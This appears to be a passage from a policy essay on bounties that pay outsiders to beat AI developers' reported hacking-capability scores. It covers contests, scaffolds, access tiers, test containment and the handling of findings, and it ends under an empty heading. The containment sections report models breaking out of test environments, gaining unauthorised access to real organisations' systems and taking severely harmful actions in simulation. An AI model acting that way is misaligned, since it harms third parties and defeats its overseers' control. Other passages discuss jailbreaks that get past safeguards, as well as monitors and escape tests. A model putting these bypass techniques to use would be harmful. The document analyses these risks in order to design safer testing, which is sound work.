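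CAI's percentile in Cyber Apocalypse also depends on which teams are counted. It came 859th, in the top 11% of the 8,129 registered teams. But about half of those teams solved nothing, and CAI was in the top 22% of the 3,994 that solved at least one challenge. Petrov and Volkov offer a measure that depends less on who signed up. They estimate that the agents had a 50% chance of solving a challenge that takes the median participant about an hour.

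It is unclear how much the agents did alone. Petrov and Volkov describe the entrants in the first contest as fully autonomous, while *CAI* (2025) describes CAI's entry as "mostly autonomous", with minimal human supervision. This hardly matters in a contest for fun, but in a bounty a well-timed human hint could take a model past the reported score, so the rules would have to specify how much help entrants may give.

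### Who took part, and for how much work

Palisade had trouble finding entrants. It invited nine start-ups that build AI hacking tools, expecting them to be eager to advertise that their agent beat most humans. None accepted, and most did not reply. It also invited three groups of researchers and two leading AI developers, and one of each accepted. The other outsiders, three individuals and the start-up that makes CAI, approached Palisade uninvited.

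Palisade guesses that the start-ups either already had customers and didn't need publicity, or preferred to prove themselves in established bug bounties. Direct invitations produced two teams out of fourteen, and one of those came from a leading AI developer, the kind of company whose scores a bounty is supposed to check. Palisade had not thought to invite the start-up that did best, which is a point in favour of open entry.

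CAI's developers spent about 500 hours on their scaffold, while James Lucassen, who entered as Imperturbable, spent 17. Lucassen adapted Claude Code and EnIGMA, an existing academic scaffold, and rewrote the prompts to stop the model guessing at flags, make it examine each challenge before choosing a strategy, and steer it towards tools it could handle. Both entries solved 19 challenges, but that is so close to the maximum score that the tie doesn't show whether the extra hours made CAI's scaffold any better. Cyber Apocalypse might have shown this, but Lucassen did not enter it.

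CAI won $750 for finishing first among the AI teams, 30 minutes ahead of the next. The prize came to $1.50 for each hour its developers had spent, so it cannot have been why they built CAI. Palisade paid little to see work that people had mostly done for other reasons. An organiser could not count on paying so little if it needed entrants to spend weeks on one particular model and one developer's evaluation.

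### Paying for scaffolds directly

The 2024–25 bounty from Britain's AISI paid much more and asked for something different. In the first of two stages, applicants submitted either a design for an evaluation of autonomous abilities, such as a test of whether a model could copy itself across the internet, or a proposal for a scaffold. AISI gave feedback and chose which submissions would go ahead. Those building evaluations then received £2,000 for computing, and AISI offered to comment on their work as it developed and to match people with similar ideas. Finished work was due by 15 March 2025.

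AISI expected to pay £100–200 per hour of development for a successful evaluation task. The total would usually be £3,000 to £15,000, depending on the time needed and the quality of the result, with more for exceptional work. At those hourly rates, 500 hours of work like CAI's would cost £50,000 to £100,000.

AISI extended the deadline for first-stage applications by two weeks, to 14 December 2024, because more people were interested than it had expected. Palisade had found less interest than it expected among start-ups. The two programmes are hard to compare directly because AISI is a government body and was asking for a different product, but AISI's applicants risked much less. They could find out whether AISI liked an idea before they built it, and evaluation builders who reached the building stage had money for computing.

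AISI proposed to buy or license scaffolds, and required entrants to deliver them in a form that would run in Inspect, its testing software. An evaluator that owns a better scaffold can use it on every model it tests afterwards, without giving the scaffold's author access to unreleased models. This is an advantage over a contest like Palisade's, which produces only a score for the models available that month. An elicitation bounty could have the same advantage if winners had to hand over their scaffolds, because the developer could use them to improve its next reported score as well as correct the last one.

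### Claims about newer models

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which about 100 experts helped to write, states that third parties have "reportedly used scaffolding to reveal greater cyber capabilities" in some models than pre-release testing had measured. Neither of the two sources it cites quite shows this.

In Palisade's InterCode paper, Turtayev and colleagues say their result contradicts OpenAI's system card for GPT-4o, which had suggested that the model was poor at hacking. But they did not repeat OpenAI's tests. Their baselines are the academic results and DeepMind's score for Gemini.

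The other is an August 2025 blog post by XBOW, a company that sells automated penetration testing (authorised attempts to break into a customer's systems). OpenAI had said at GPT-5's launch that the model's hacking abilities were comparable to those of its predecessors. *XBOW Unleashes GPT-5’s Hidden Hacking Power, Doubling Performance* (de Moor and Ziegler, 2025) agrees that GPT-5 performed as expected by itself, but reports that inside XBOW's platform it doubled the performance of the company's agent and found far more ways into the systems it attacked.

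If XBOW's account is right, an outside company with a better scaffold found within days or weeks that GPT-5 was a great advance in a dangerous area, after OpenAI had publicly said it was not. That would be the closest any case here comes to an outsider beating a reported score, but XBOW did not run OpenAI's tests. timkellogg.me's *Bluesky Thread* (2025) describes a chart from the post that shows success rates on XBOW's internal benchmark, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 just under 60% and GPT-5 at about 85%. Because the chart compares different models inside XBOW's platform, it shows that GPT-5 did better than its rivals there, but not how far OpenAI's score for GPT-5 was below what the model could do. A rise from 60% to 85% is also not a doubling, so the headline presumably rests on some other comparison. XBOW also had an obvious commercial interest in saying that its platform brought out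 abilities OpenAI had missed. An organiser could not have paid a bounty on this evidence, though it would have had good reason to ask XBOW to try OpenAI's own tasks.

Bengio and colleagues also say that an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software in a leading contest, which put it in the top 5% of more than 400 mostly human teams. They appear to have merged two events. The 77% matches their own later account of the AI Cyber Challenge, which DARPA, the American defence research agency, ran for AI-based systems. The ranking matches Palisade's AI vs. Humans, where the agents solved prepared puzzles. Taken at face value, the combined claim considerably overstates what outsiders had shown.

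Palisade's later work suggests that newer models may need less help. In *GPT-5 at CTFs*, Reworr, Petrov and Volkov (2025) entered GPT-5 in three live contests between August and November 2025 with hardly any scaffold. They either pasted each challenge into ChatGPT with a four-sentence prompt or used OpenAI's coding agent Codex. If a solution failed, they showed the model the error message. In the hardest contest, which drew some of the world's best teams, GPT-5 came 25th of the 368 teams that solved anything. In the other two it came 49th of 474 and 43rd of 518.

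One of its challenges supplied 19 signed messages and the code that signed them. GPT-5 recovered the secret key in 35 minutes by exploiting a slight unevenness in the random noise meant to hide it. Only 32 teams solved the challenge, and the median human time was almost six hours. The organisers had written the challenges for the contest, so GPT-5 could not have memorised the answers.

No developer had reported a score on these challenges, and the people running GPT-5 helped it a little, but the result still complicates the case for a bounty. GPT-4o needed extra tools, more turns and forced formatting to pass a high-school test, while GPT-5 beat most of an elite field through a chat window. If models increasingly perform at their best without special setup, skilled outsiders will have less to add on tasks of this kind. XBOW's experience with GPT-5 suggests the opposite, perhaps because breaking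 into a live system takes many more steps than solving a self-contained puzzle. The elicitation gap may be shrinking on short tasks but staying wide on long ones.

A good result in one contest is also a poor predictor of results in the next. Bengio and colleagues report that one AI system finished in the top 3% of picoCTF in 2025, then solved no challenges in PlaidCTF, a professional contest. CAI's results also fell between Palisade's two events, though less sharply. An outsider who does well on new challenges may only have faced easier ones, so a bounty has to use the tasks on which the developer reported its score.

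Outsiders can rarely beat reported scores at present. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* describes one arrangement in which an outside evaluator worked with OpenAI to test a 2026 model. One of its three sets of tests has the model attack real commercial software and hardware, with no planted flaws and no hint about where to look. But an evaluator in this position is helping the developer assess the model and, unlike a rival, has no reason to prove the assessment wrong.

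Google DeepMind's score for Gemini 2.0 Flash on hacking challenges is a good example of one that a bounty might target. Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025) report in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* that an experimental version of the model solved 11 of 50 challenges, including 4 of the 28 rated medium and 1 of the 12 rated hard. They concluded that current AI mainly makes attackers faster and lets them do more, without giving them breakthrough abilities. A better scaffold had plenty of room to raise the score. However, DeepMind had bought unpublished challenges so that no model could have seen the answers in training. Outsiders could build their own scaffolds for Gemini, but they could not show that they had beaten the reported score without access to those 50 challenges.

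## Model access and containment

An outsider who had DeepMind's 50 challenges would still need a version of Gemini that would attempt them. Developers run the same model under different restrictions for different users. The version entrants get affects what a higher score would show and how many people an organiser could safely admit.

### What each level of access allows

| Access | What an entrant can do | Difficulty for a bounty |
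|---|---|---|
| Public product | Write prompts and build a scaffold, with all safeguards on | Safeguards may block the test tasks |
| Reduced safeguards | Do the same with some or all filters off | Developers vet users, and the model may still refuse |
| Helpful-only model | Test ability with few or no refusals | A dishonest entrant could get help with almost anything |
| Fine-tuning | Train the model further on chosen examples | Training can strip out safeguards or teach the test answers |
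| Downloadable weights | Run, alter and retrain a private copy | Nobody can monitor the copy or take it back |

A model with reduced safeguards is easy to confuse with a helpful-only model. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes hacking tests in which the models ran without the usual classifiers and monitoring but kept their safety training, so they could still refuse. OpenAI gives some life scientists special access that allows more detailed answers on topics with both peaceful and harmful uses but still blocks help with weapons.

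Fine-tuning access can let participants remove a model's safety training. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) cites several studies in which researchers did this undetected through companies' own fine-tuning services. Fine-tuning can also make a model better at the task being tested. Whether a bounty should reward such gains depends on the threat, because a thief who has stolen the weights can retrain the model and a criminal using an ordinary chat product cannot. An organiser could set separate baselines for the two cases.

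If a developer has published a model's weights, entrants need only enough hardware to run it, and the organiser does not control access. If the model is closed, giving entrants the weights would create a worse risk than the one the bounty is meant to measure. Levermore's plan for Rethink Priorities mentions a compromise in which testers could study the model's inner workings in a secure room but could not take a copy away.

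Entrants also need the model to stay the same while they work. Longpre and colleagues list this among the things researchers need but closed systems rarely provide. If a developer updates the model or its filters during a contest, a scaffold that beat the reported score may no longer do so.

### Telling refusal from inability

A bounty open to users of the public product could pay for a jailbreak by mistake. Suppose a model with its safeguards on fails 60 of 100 hacking tasks, 30 because a filter stopped it and 30 because they were too hard. An entrant who disguises the requests to get past the filter might get the model to complete 20 more tasks without making it any more capable.

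The organiser might not notice, because the causes of failure look alike from outside. Longpre and colleagues point out that a user who gets no answer often cannot tell whether a filter blocked the question, the model declined, or the interface cut off the reply.

Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports that Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3% on a test of scientific research that isn't specifically about dangerous skills. Anthropic attributes the gap to tasks where Fable's safeguards intervened. Someone who got past those safeguards could add 0.7 points to Fable's score without improving on Anthropic's elicitation.

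For hacking tests, Anthropic avoids this problem by reporting scores for Mythos, such as 76.3% on a test called CyScenarioBench. But a member of the public trying to beat that score would have access only to Fable. They would need a jailbreak just to match Anthropic's testers, and then a better scaffold to beat them. If nobody succeeded, the most likely explanation would be that the safeguards had worked. Biology would be harder still, because Anthropic has said that Fable models block professional questions about biology and drug development.

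### Twenty vetted people for a week

A bounty open to everyone has to use a version of the model that is poorly suited to measuring capability. Using a more suitable version requires admitting fewer entrants, because each one could leak secrets or misuse the model.

Levermore's open contest, described earlier, worked within the limits of the public product. His report for Rethink Priorities also sketched a smaller format, with about 20 trusted testers working on a developer's private systems for a week. A third party would choose them through trial tasks, then check finalists for criminal records and past leaks of confidential information. Those who passed would sign a non-disclosure agreement and work at terminals on site, an arrangement borrowed from Hack the Pentagon, a bug bounty run by the American defence department.

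He estimated the cost at $260,000. Travel, lodging and other expenses would take $60,000, or $3,000 per participant. Prizes of up to $100,000 each would take $200,000, an average of $10,000 per participant. He put staff time at four months, but the items he listed add up to six: four for recruitment and checks, one for writing the criteria and one for working with participants.

A week is short for this kind of work. It would have been enough for James Lucassen's 17-hour entry in Palisade's first contest, but one person could not have built CAI's scaffold in that time. Tests have also grown longer since 2023. In the hacking tests that Anthropic investigated in 2026, single runs took roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work. An entrant could run many copies at once, but would have few chances to read the results, change the scaffold and try again. The format would work better if entrants brought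 scaffolds they had already built.

Levermore thought developers unlikely to give bounty hunters extra access. They now give it to many outsiders for other reasons. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, revised in October 2026, offers three tiers of reduced hacking safeguards on Mythos and several other models:

- Defense Access covers work such as analysing malware and confirming vulnerabilities. Individuals can apply, including bug bounty hunters. They show a government photo ID, may have to take a live selfie, and should hear back in two days.
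- Red Team Access adds the writing of exploits and authorised attacks on computer systems. Only organisations can apply, for up to 75 users. The target for a decision is two weeks, but high demand has made reviews slower.
- Specialized Access is for organisations that test critical systems such as power grids, and allows up to 25 users. Anthropic reviews each application with the American government.

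Levermore wanted to test whether applicants were good at the work, whereas Anthropic checks whether they have a legitimate reason for it and can keep their access secure. A testing firm can qualify for Red Team Access through an industry accreditation or a recent public credit for finding a vulnerability. It must also confirm that it controls its staff's devices, restricts outgoing network traffic and carries out background checks. Meeting these requirements does not show that the firm can build a good scaffold.

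Anthropic's rules would also exclude some of the most promising entrants. An individual like Lucassen could get only Defense Access, which does not include writing exploits. OpenAI's biology programme has similar barriers, since applicants must be verifiably affiliated with an organisation and authorised to apply on its behalf.

Even an approved entrant would depend on the developer whose score they were trying to beat. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that breaks its policies. It also keeps users' data by default to watch for misuse, so it could read an entrant's method before the entrant submitted it. These rules are sensible for customers, but for a bounty the developer would need to promise in writing that access will last until the contest closes and that it will not use what it sees to revise its score before the entrant submits.

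### Submitting a method

An organiser could avoid much of this trade-off by asking entrants for a method and running the dangerous part itself. For hacking, the contest might work as follows:

1. The organiser fixes the model, the inference budget and a standard format for scaffolds, as AISI did when it asked for scaffolds that would run in its Inspect software.
2. It publishes harmless practice tasks that use the same tools and layout as the real test, such as puzzles from old hacking competitions.
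3. Entrants build and tune their scaffolds on the practice tasks, using whatever version of the model they can get.
4. They send in the code. The organiser connects it to a helpful-only model and runs it, inside a sealed environment, on held-out tasks that entrants never see.
5. The organiser returns the score and keeps everything else.

If the developer had reported that its model completed 40 of 100 tasks and an entrant's scaffold completed 46, the entrant would learn only the new score, without seeing the tasks, the model's answers or any working attack. Hundreds of people could compete without getting direct access to the unrestricted model. DeepMind could offer a bounty on its 50 unpublished challenges without showing them to anyone new.

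The design also separates refusal from inability. If the developer measured its baseline on the same helpful-only model, any improvement has to come from better elicitation. A scaffold that only disguises requests would not raise the score, because the model already attempts the tasks without it.

The organiser would pay for the computing, so it would need to limit entries. Anthropic charges at least $40 per million output tokens for Mythos 5.2. At that price, one attempt at each of 50 tasks, with 500,000 output tokens per attempt, would cost $1,000 before charges for input. Twenty attempts at each task, the number Project Naptime used, would cost $20,000 per entry. The organiser could first run each scaffold on the practice tasks and admit only those that beat the developer's own scaffold there.

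#### What the design gives up

The greatest loss is feedback. Palisade could improve its InterCode scaffold partly because it saw the model trying to use tools that were missing. An entrant who sees only a score cannot tell whether the model lacked the skill or just a program it needed. A scaffold that would have doubled the score might fail on every task because of one bad file path.

If the organiser returns full records from the practice tasks, it should run those tasks on a model with its safeguards on. With the helpful-only model, an entrant could slip a question about weapons into the scaffold's prompts, which the entrant writes, and read the answer in the records. A score alone is much safer to release, since a whole number from 0 to 100 carries less than seven bits of information.

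Entrants who develop a scaffold on a weaker public model could also discard an idea that would have worked well on the stronger one. The Naptime scaffold, for example, helped GPT-4 Turbo far more than GPT-3.5 Turbo. This should matter less where the public and restricted versions are the same underlying model, as with Fable and Mythos, provided the safeguards do not interfere with the practice tasks.

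A scaffold that runs by itself also cannot show what a person and a model could do together, which is the concern with some threats. Anthropic's CB-1 threshold, for instance, depends on how much a model helps a person, and testing that directly requires people to work with the model. The design therefore suits tests of autonomous hacking better than tests of how much a model helps a novice in a laboratory. Even in hacking, an expert watching the run might rescue a stuck model, so a winning score would still understate the danger.

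Entrants could submit training examples if the organiser was willing to fine-tune the model for them. The organiser would then have to inspect the examples for dangerous material and pay for the training.

Finally, entrants would have to hand over their code. That may not bother an academic, but a company like XBOW, whose business depends on its platform, might refuse to show it to an evaluator, let alone to an AI developer. The organiser could promise to delete losing entries, but it would need to keep winning ones as evidence.

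### Why the organiser should run the environment

Entrants could instead run the tests on their own computers and send in the results, but that would be dangerous. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems during hacking tests. The models were told that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected.

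The same outside partner had built all four tests. When Anthropic reported the first three incidents, it named the partner as Irregular, a specialist in this kind of evaluation. Neither company had known about the open connection. Anthropic found those three incidents in July, after a similar disclosure by OpenAI prompted it to review about 141,000 test runs. The two affected organisations it had reached had noticed nothing. The fourth incident happened in January and went undetected for more than six months. If specialists can miss an open connection for that long, an organiser should not expect dozens of entrants, each with a home-made environment, to do better.

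The safeguards that interfere with capability measurements also help contain the model. According to Anthropic, the classifiers on Claude Fable 5 would have blocked the three incidents it has studied closely. Evaluators reasonably turned such safeguards off to measure what the model could do, but that left the environment as the only barrier. The models' own judgement did not reliably prevent harm. In Anthropic's simulation of one incident, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. Anthropic is unsure how well the simulation predicts behaviour on real systems.

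A bounty could increase this risk. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) observes that hacking tests favour persistence and creativity in getting around obstacles. Entrants would compete to bring out those qualities in a model, and time spent checking the network settings would not improve their scores.

The same document lists what Anthropic now asks of organisations that test its unreleased models with reduced hacking safeguards. An organiser could adopt most of it:

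- The test environment should connect only to the model, and evaluators should confirm this before every evaluation. The keys that give access to the model stay outside, which would also stop an entrant's code from stealing them.
- Before the real runs, evaluators should have the model itself try to escape, under close supervision and without internet access.
- They should check that every task is solvable, because a model facing an impossible task is more likely to look for a way out.
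- Prompts should set limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet"), since a claim that there is no internet may be false. In a bounty, the organiser would have to add these limits itself and prevent the scaffold from removing them.
- A monitor should watch each run and stop it if the model goes out of bounds.

Under central control, one mistake in the shared environment affects every entry. All four of Anthropic's incidents came from a single partner's tests. But an organiser can inspect one environment far more thoroughly than a hundred, and it has only one set of records to search when something goes wrong.

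Sealing the environment correctly may not be enough. In the incident that prompted Anthropic's review, OpenAI's models escaped from a closed test environment through a previously unknown flaw. In the British institute's tests, Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions after testers had deliberately given it internet access. Some dangerous skills, such as a model's ability to copy itself across the internet, are hard to test offline. An organiser should leave those out of a bounty unless it can reliably detect and halt a run that goes too far.

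### Permission to test

Entrants also need assurance that the developer will not ban or sue them. In 2024 Longpre and colleagues found that leading AI companies' terms of service prohibited independent research into most of the sensitive flaws in their models. Companies had suspended researchers' accounts without warning or a chance to appeal. A ban can disrupt far more than the project that caused it, because researchers may need the same account for all their other work.

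Longpre and colleagues proposed two protections for people who test models in good faith and follow agreed rules. A legal safe harbour is a promise not to sue them, and a technical safe harbour protects their accounts from suspension. For the technical safe harbour, the developer could let a trusted university or non-profit decide which accounts qualify, or give suspended researchers a transparent way to appeal. In a bounty, the organiser could decide which accounts qualify and send the developer a list of entrants' accounts. Otherwise an automated system might ban an entrant for doing what the contest asked.

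Security researchers already have some protection of this kind. According to CyberScoop, the US Justice Department announced four years ago that it would no longer bring criminal charges over good-faith security research under the country's main anti-hacking law. In January 2026, HackerOne (2026) introduced a standard safe harbour for research on AI. Organisations that adopt it agree to treat good-faith testing as authorised, take no legal action over it, grant limited exemptions from their terms of service, and support researchers if a third party brings a claim over authorised work.

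The promise covers only AI systems that the adopting organisation owns or controls. An independent evaluator could therefore run a bounty on Claude or GPT-6, but it would need the developer's agreement to give entrants this protection. That weakens one attraction of Levermore's open contest, which is that others could organise it without the developer's help.

Adoption is also voluntary, and HackerOne notes that it doesn't change which systems a programme allows people to test. The safe harbour covers activities such as probing a model's behaviour and bypassing its safety measures. It less obviously covers building a better scaffold, which need not expose a flaw or bypass a safeguard, so the rules of an elicitation bounty should list scaffold-building as permitted work. HackerOne's guidance also says that an organisation should not decide alone whether someone acted in good faith, and that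 it cannot withdraw protection retroactively. Both provisions would help entrants, including a winner whose result embarrassed the developer.

If a model breaks into an unrelated system during a test, the owner of that system is not bound by any promise the developer has made. Entrants who ran hacking tests at home could face the owner's claims themselves. If they only submitted code, the organiser would run the model and would probably be liable for the damage.

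## Hazards of the reward and the handling of findings

Even if the organiser runs every test safely, an elicitation bounty pays people to work out how to make a model more dangerous. Levermore's report for Rethink Priorities compares the most harmful results of such testing with gain-of-function research, in which biologists study a virus or bacterium by making it more infectious or deadly. His examples are a successful phishing scam and a model that copies itself without human help.

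Researchers who engineer viruses and those who build elicitation scaffolds both create the thing they are worried about to learn whether it is possible. An engineered virus can spread from a single infected laboratory worker, while a scaffold does nothing until somebody connects it to a capable model. But a scaffold is much easier to copy, so an organiser could never be sure of having deleted every copy.

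### What entrants might produce, share and learn

Entrants might cause harm while trying to win. ARC Evals used a virtual environment to test whether GPT-4 could copy itself, and Levermore worried that a less careful person might try this on the open internet, or send phishing emails to real people. He thought a trial programme would carry little risk, because the organiser could pause it at the first sign of trouble. But he found it plausible that paying the public to look for new capabilities would eventually become more dangerous than having professionals do it. Most of this hazard goes away if entrants only submit code for the organiser to run.

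Bounty hunters would still know how their own methods worked. Hjalmar Wijk, a researcher at ARC Evals, told Levermore he was concerned that they might share techniques others could use, and thought the problem needed more serious study. A scaffold can also work on models other than the one in the contest. Naptime, for example, ran models from two companies, and it helped a stronger model more than a weaker one. If that pattern holds generally, a scaffold that leaks today will become more useful to criminals as the models they can download improve.

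Alex Rice, HackerOne's chief technology officer when Levermore interviewed him, argued that if a model has the potential for dangerous misuse, well-resourced people with bad intentions will probably find it whether or not there is a bounty. In his view, a bounty only makes it more likely that well-intentioned people find it first.

There is good evidence that attackers do not need help with jailbreaks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, cite a report that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains members to jailbreak models for help with weapons and attacks. Research by one of the two writers found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models by combining simple, already public techniques.

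Rice's argument is weaker for elicitation, because a large prize can pay for a method that nobody was about to build. CAI's developers had other reasons to build their scaffold, but few people would spend hundreds of hours on one developer's evaluation without a reward. Levermore accepted Rice's point only if the dangerous instructions would be about as likely to appear without the bounty. The ideal winning method would therefore be one that the developer had missed and attackers were going to find anyway. An organiser cannot reliably tell such a method from one that exists only because of the prize.

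Rice was also talking about well-resourced attackers, such as a government's hackers, who may be able to build an excellent scaffold themselves. A teenager who could not build one may still be able to run a copy.

Finding a problem first is also less useful when nobody can fix it. A developer cannot patch a capability as it would a jailbreak, and restricting its own model does not stop people from using a scaffold that also works on a competitor's model or on one that anyone can download. Finding the problem first mainly provides time to prepare.

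Levermore also considered whether bounties might teach people skills they later use to do harm. Rice told him that people very rarely learn ethical hacking and then move into crime, and that criminal groups have their own training programmes. Rice's company makes money from bounties, but Levermore found the argument plausible and suggested deferring to the security industry's experience. That seems reasonable for hacking, where defenders need the same skills and many employers pay for them. The industry's experience is much weaker evidence about people who become good at extracting weapons advice from a model.

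### Findings that would have been public

An organiser could limit the spread of methods by requiring entrants to keep them secret, but the public might then hear less than it does now. People already publish alarming things they get models to do, and a bounty might persuade them to report these privately instead. Akash Wasil, whom Levermore consulted, pointed to the disclosures in early 2023 about Sydney, a chatbot in Microsoft's Bing search engine that had unsettled a reporter. Wasil argued that these disclosures did very little harm and made policymakers interested in the risks of AI.

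The same could happen to findings about capability. Google's Project Zero, Palisade and XBOW published their own results. Under the terms of today's jailbreak bounties, they would have needed a developer's consent.

Levermore thought a public bounty was still more likely than an audit to lead to disclosure, because contracts and personal ties hold auditors back. He wanted organisers to publish entries by default, and judges to explain publicly why they withheld any that seemed too dangerous. The main jailbreak bounties since then have not published entries by default.

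Barton-Cooper and Gleave criticise Anthropic's and OpenAI's agreements for setting no time limit on silence. Under the older custom in computer security, a researcher kept quiet for a few months while the company fixed the flaw, could warn other affected parties privately in the meantime, and then published. The agreements also leave it unclear whether someone who finds a jailbreak that works on several companies' models may tell more than one of those companies. Barton-Cooper and Gleave conclude that the agreements do more for the companies' reputations than for public safety.

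They also suspect that secrecy puts off skilled people, though their evidence is a handful of comments on the forum Hacker News. Both look for jailbreaks themselves and would gain from looser terms, but anyone can check the wording they quote.

Their proposed agreement would keep harmful outputs and full prompts secret, but let researchers describe their work in general terms once the developer has fixed the problem or a set period has passed. Researchers could always tell governments and other affected developers about the problem. An elicitation bounty could adopt these terms, except that it would have to rely on the set period, because the developer might never have a fix to announce.

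### Which domains to leave out

The hazards are smallest in hacking. An organiser can plant a flaw in a program written for the contest, so that a model exploiting it does not break into a real system. The skill also has a large legitimate use. In explaining what Fable 5's filters are meant to block, Anthropic cites the security community's long-held view that defenders gain more than attackers when researchers find flaws and report them responsibly. Anthropic still blocks the automatic writing of exploits, and it prohibits work on ransomware or on sabotaging power and water systems. An organiser could similarly pay for attacks on planted flaws but leave out tasks that involve self-spreading malware.

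Tasks that use real software, like some of Irregular's, need more care. A winning entry could expose an unknown weakness in software people use every day, and the organiser would have to warn the manufacturer before publishing anything.

Biology has fewer safe stand-ins for dangerous tasks than cybersecurity does. An organiser can ask a model to plan or troubleshoot work with a harmless microbe, but as the task gets closer to building a weapon, a good answer becomes dangerous. A working recipe for a pathogen could be used outside the contest, unlike a working attack on a program invented for it. The answer is also hard to check, because nobody could responsibly follow the recipe to see whether it works. If it does work, vaccines and treatments take far longer to produce than a software patch.

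Anthropic already treats biology and hacking differently. Its biology bounty is closed and confidential. Its programme for hacking-related jailbreaks of Fable 5 pays nothing, but according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave it accepts reports from anyone without a non-disclosure agreement. Researchers may publish once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic, and may warn other developers. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think Anthropic opened this programme because of outside pressure rather than because the risks differ in severity. They may be right about the motive, but it makes sense to be more open about hacking because defenders can act on what they learn.

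An organiser should exclude a domain if entrants could win only by producing something that would be dangerous outside the contest, and if nobody could do much about the danger after learning of it. Designing biological weapons meets both conditions. Attacks on real software meet only the first, because the developer can usually fix the flaw, so a small contest for vetted entrants might be safe enough. Questions about harmless microbes meet neither, but the answers are also weaker evidence of whether a model could help make a weapon.

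These judgements will change as models improve. Levermore recommended that organisers review each year whether progress in AI had made public testing more dangerous and how much access they could still safely give. He advised them to stop running a bounty if it seemed too risky. He thought models might reach that point but probably would not.

This stopping rule has no threshold, so an organiser with staff and sponsors could always find a reason to continue. A year is also too long between reviews, since Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026 and Fable 5.2 in November. It would be better to review the bounty before adding each new model, and to name in advance the events that would halt it, such as a model escaping from the test environment or criminals using a leaked scaffold.

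### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

A dispute in June 2026 shows how much a single outside finding can harm a developer when nobody has agreed how to handle it. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on Tuesday 9 June, and its less restricted counterpart, Mythos 5, to a few partners. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that on Thursday night Amazon called officials in the Trump administration to share a report on how its researchers had got past Fable's safeguards. At least five other companies contacted officials.

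Officials spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. According to a source at the company, the government called at 1 p.m. and gave it 90 minutes to comply, citing a national security threat without further details. That evening the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreign nationals, including those employed by Anthropic, from both models. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it shut both models down for everyone.

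#### The dispute over its seriousness

The same day, Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* described the technique as essentially asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. The flaws it found were minor and already known. Anthropic argued that if the government applied this standard to everyone, no leading developer could release a new model.

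Later tests supported the company's view of what the technique had produced. In one case Fable had written code showing how an attacker could exploit a flaw. Anthropic found that every model it tried could do the same, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models. Anthropic also showed Amazon's report to Katie Moussouris, a security executive, who told Axios that the researchers had asked the kind of questions defenders ordinarily ask. Within days, more than 40 security leaders signed an open letter against the restrictions. According to Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026), they too argued that other leading models had the same issue.

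Officials blamed Anthropic's response. In *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, Nolan (2026) reports that the White House adviser David Sacks said the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused. Nolan also describes a report, based on unnamed sources, that the government suspected a China-linked group of using the bypass. Anthropic said officials had never raised this with the company.

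Three days after the order, Hoefer (2026) observed in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* that almost everything known about the affair was secondhand, and that much of it came from people with an interest in how others understood it. Amazon's motives are hard to judge. Fortune (2026) reports that Amazon has invested about $8 billion in Anthropic and committed up to $25 billion more, so Amazon had a lot to lose from the shutdown. It is unclear whether the government had asked Amazon to test the model.

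Anthropic and the government seem to have been addressing different questions. Anthropic asked whether the bypass had produced anything that attackers could not get elsewhere, and showed convincingly that it had not. The government appears to have worried more about what else a bypass might release from a model as capable as Mythos. An official told Axios that other models were not a comparable threat because they did not exceed the level Mythos had set. Showing that Haiku could match one result did not settle that concern. Anthropic's better evidence was that nobody had found a universal jailbreak in testing before the release.

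An elicitation win would leave less room for this kind of argument. The organiser would have a score on a known test, and could run the same scaffold on older and competing models to see whether they matched it. If a model that had been on sale for a year did equally well, an emergency order against the newer one would be hard to justify. The two sides could still disagree about whether the test measured anything dangerous.

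#### The cost

Fable 5 was unavailable for 19 days. Besides improving its filter, Anthropic promised the government earlier access to future models and their safeguards, significant computing power for testing, and staff to work alongside government evaluators. In October, Reuters' *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026) reported that the prospectus for Anthropic's planned share sale warned investors that similar government actions could happen again and seriously harm the company's reputation.

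A developer that has seen this happen might well refuse to join an elicitation bounty. Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* warns that companies may stop sharing information with government evaluators if doing so can trigger enforcement. It recommends public criteria for restricting a model, including how severe a problem must be, how much notice the company gets and how it can appeal. An emergency order would need a written finding of broad, continuing harm and would expire after 30 days unless new evidence justified renewing it. A bounty's organiser cannot impose these rules on a government, but it can decide in advance what evidence it will collect before reporting a win.

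### What should follow a win

Suppose a developer has reported that its model completes 40 of 100 hacking tasks, and an entrant's scaffold gets the model to complete 58. As soon as the organiser has confirmed the result, it should tell both the developer and the government body that tests models in the developer's country. Telling them at the same time prevents the developer from keeping the finding secret, and makes it less likely that officials first hear of it from a competitor. The notice should include the scores other models reached with the same scaffold.

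It is less obvious which part of the government should receive such a notice. A June 2026 executive order created an American clearinghouse for AI security, but Just Security describes its purpose as voluntary cooperation on software flaws. The clearinghouse could take a report of a bug that a model had found, but a report that a model is better at finding bugs than its developer thought would fit better with an institute that evaluates models.

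#### When to publish

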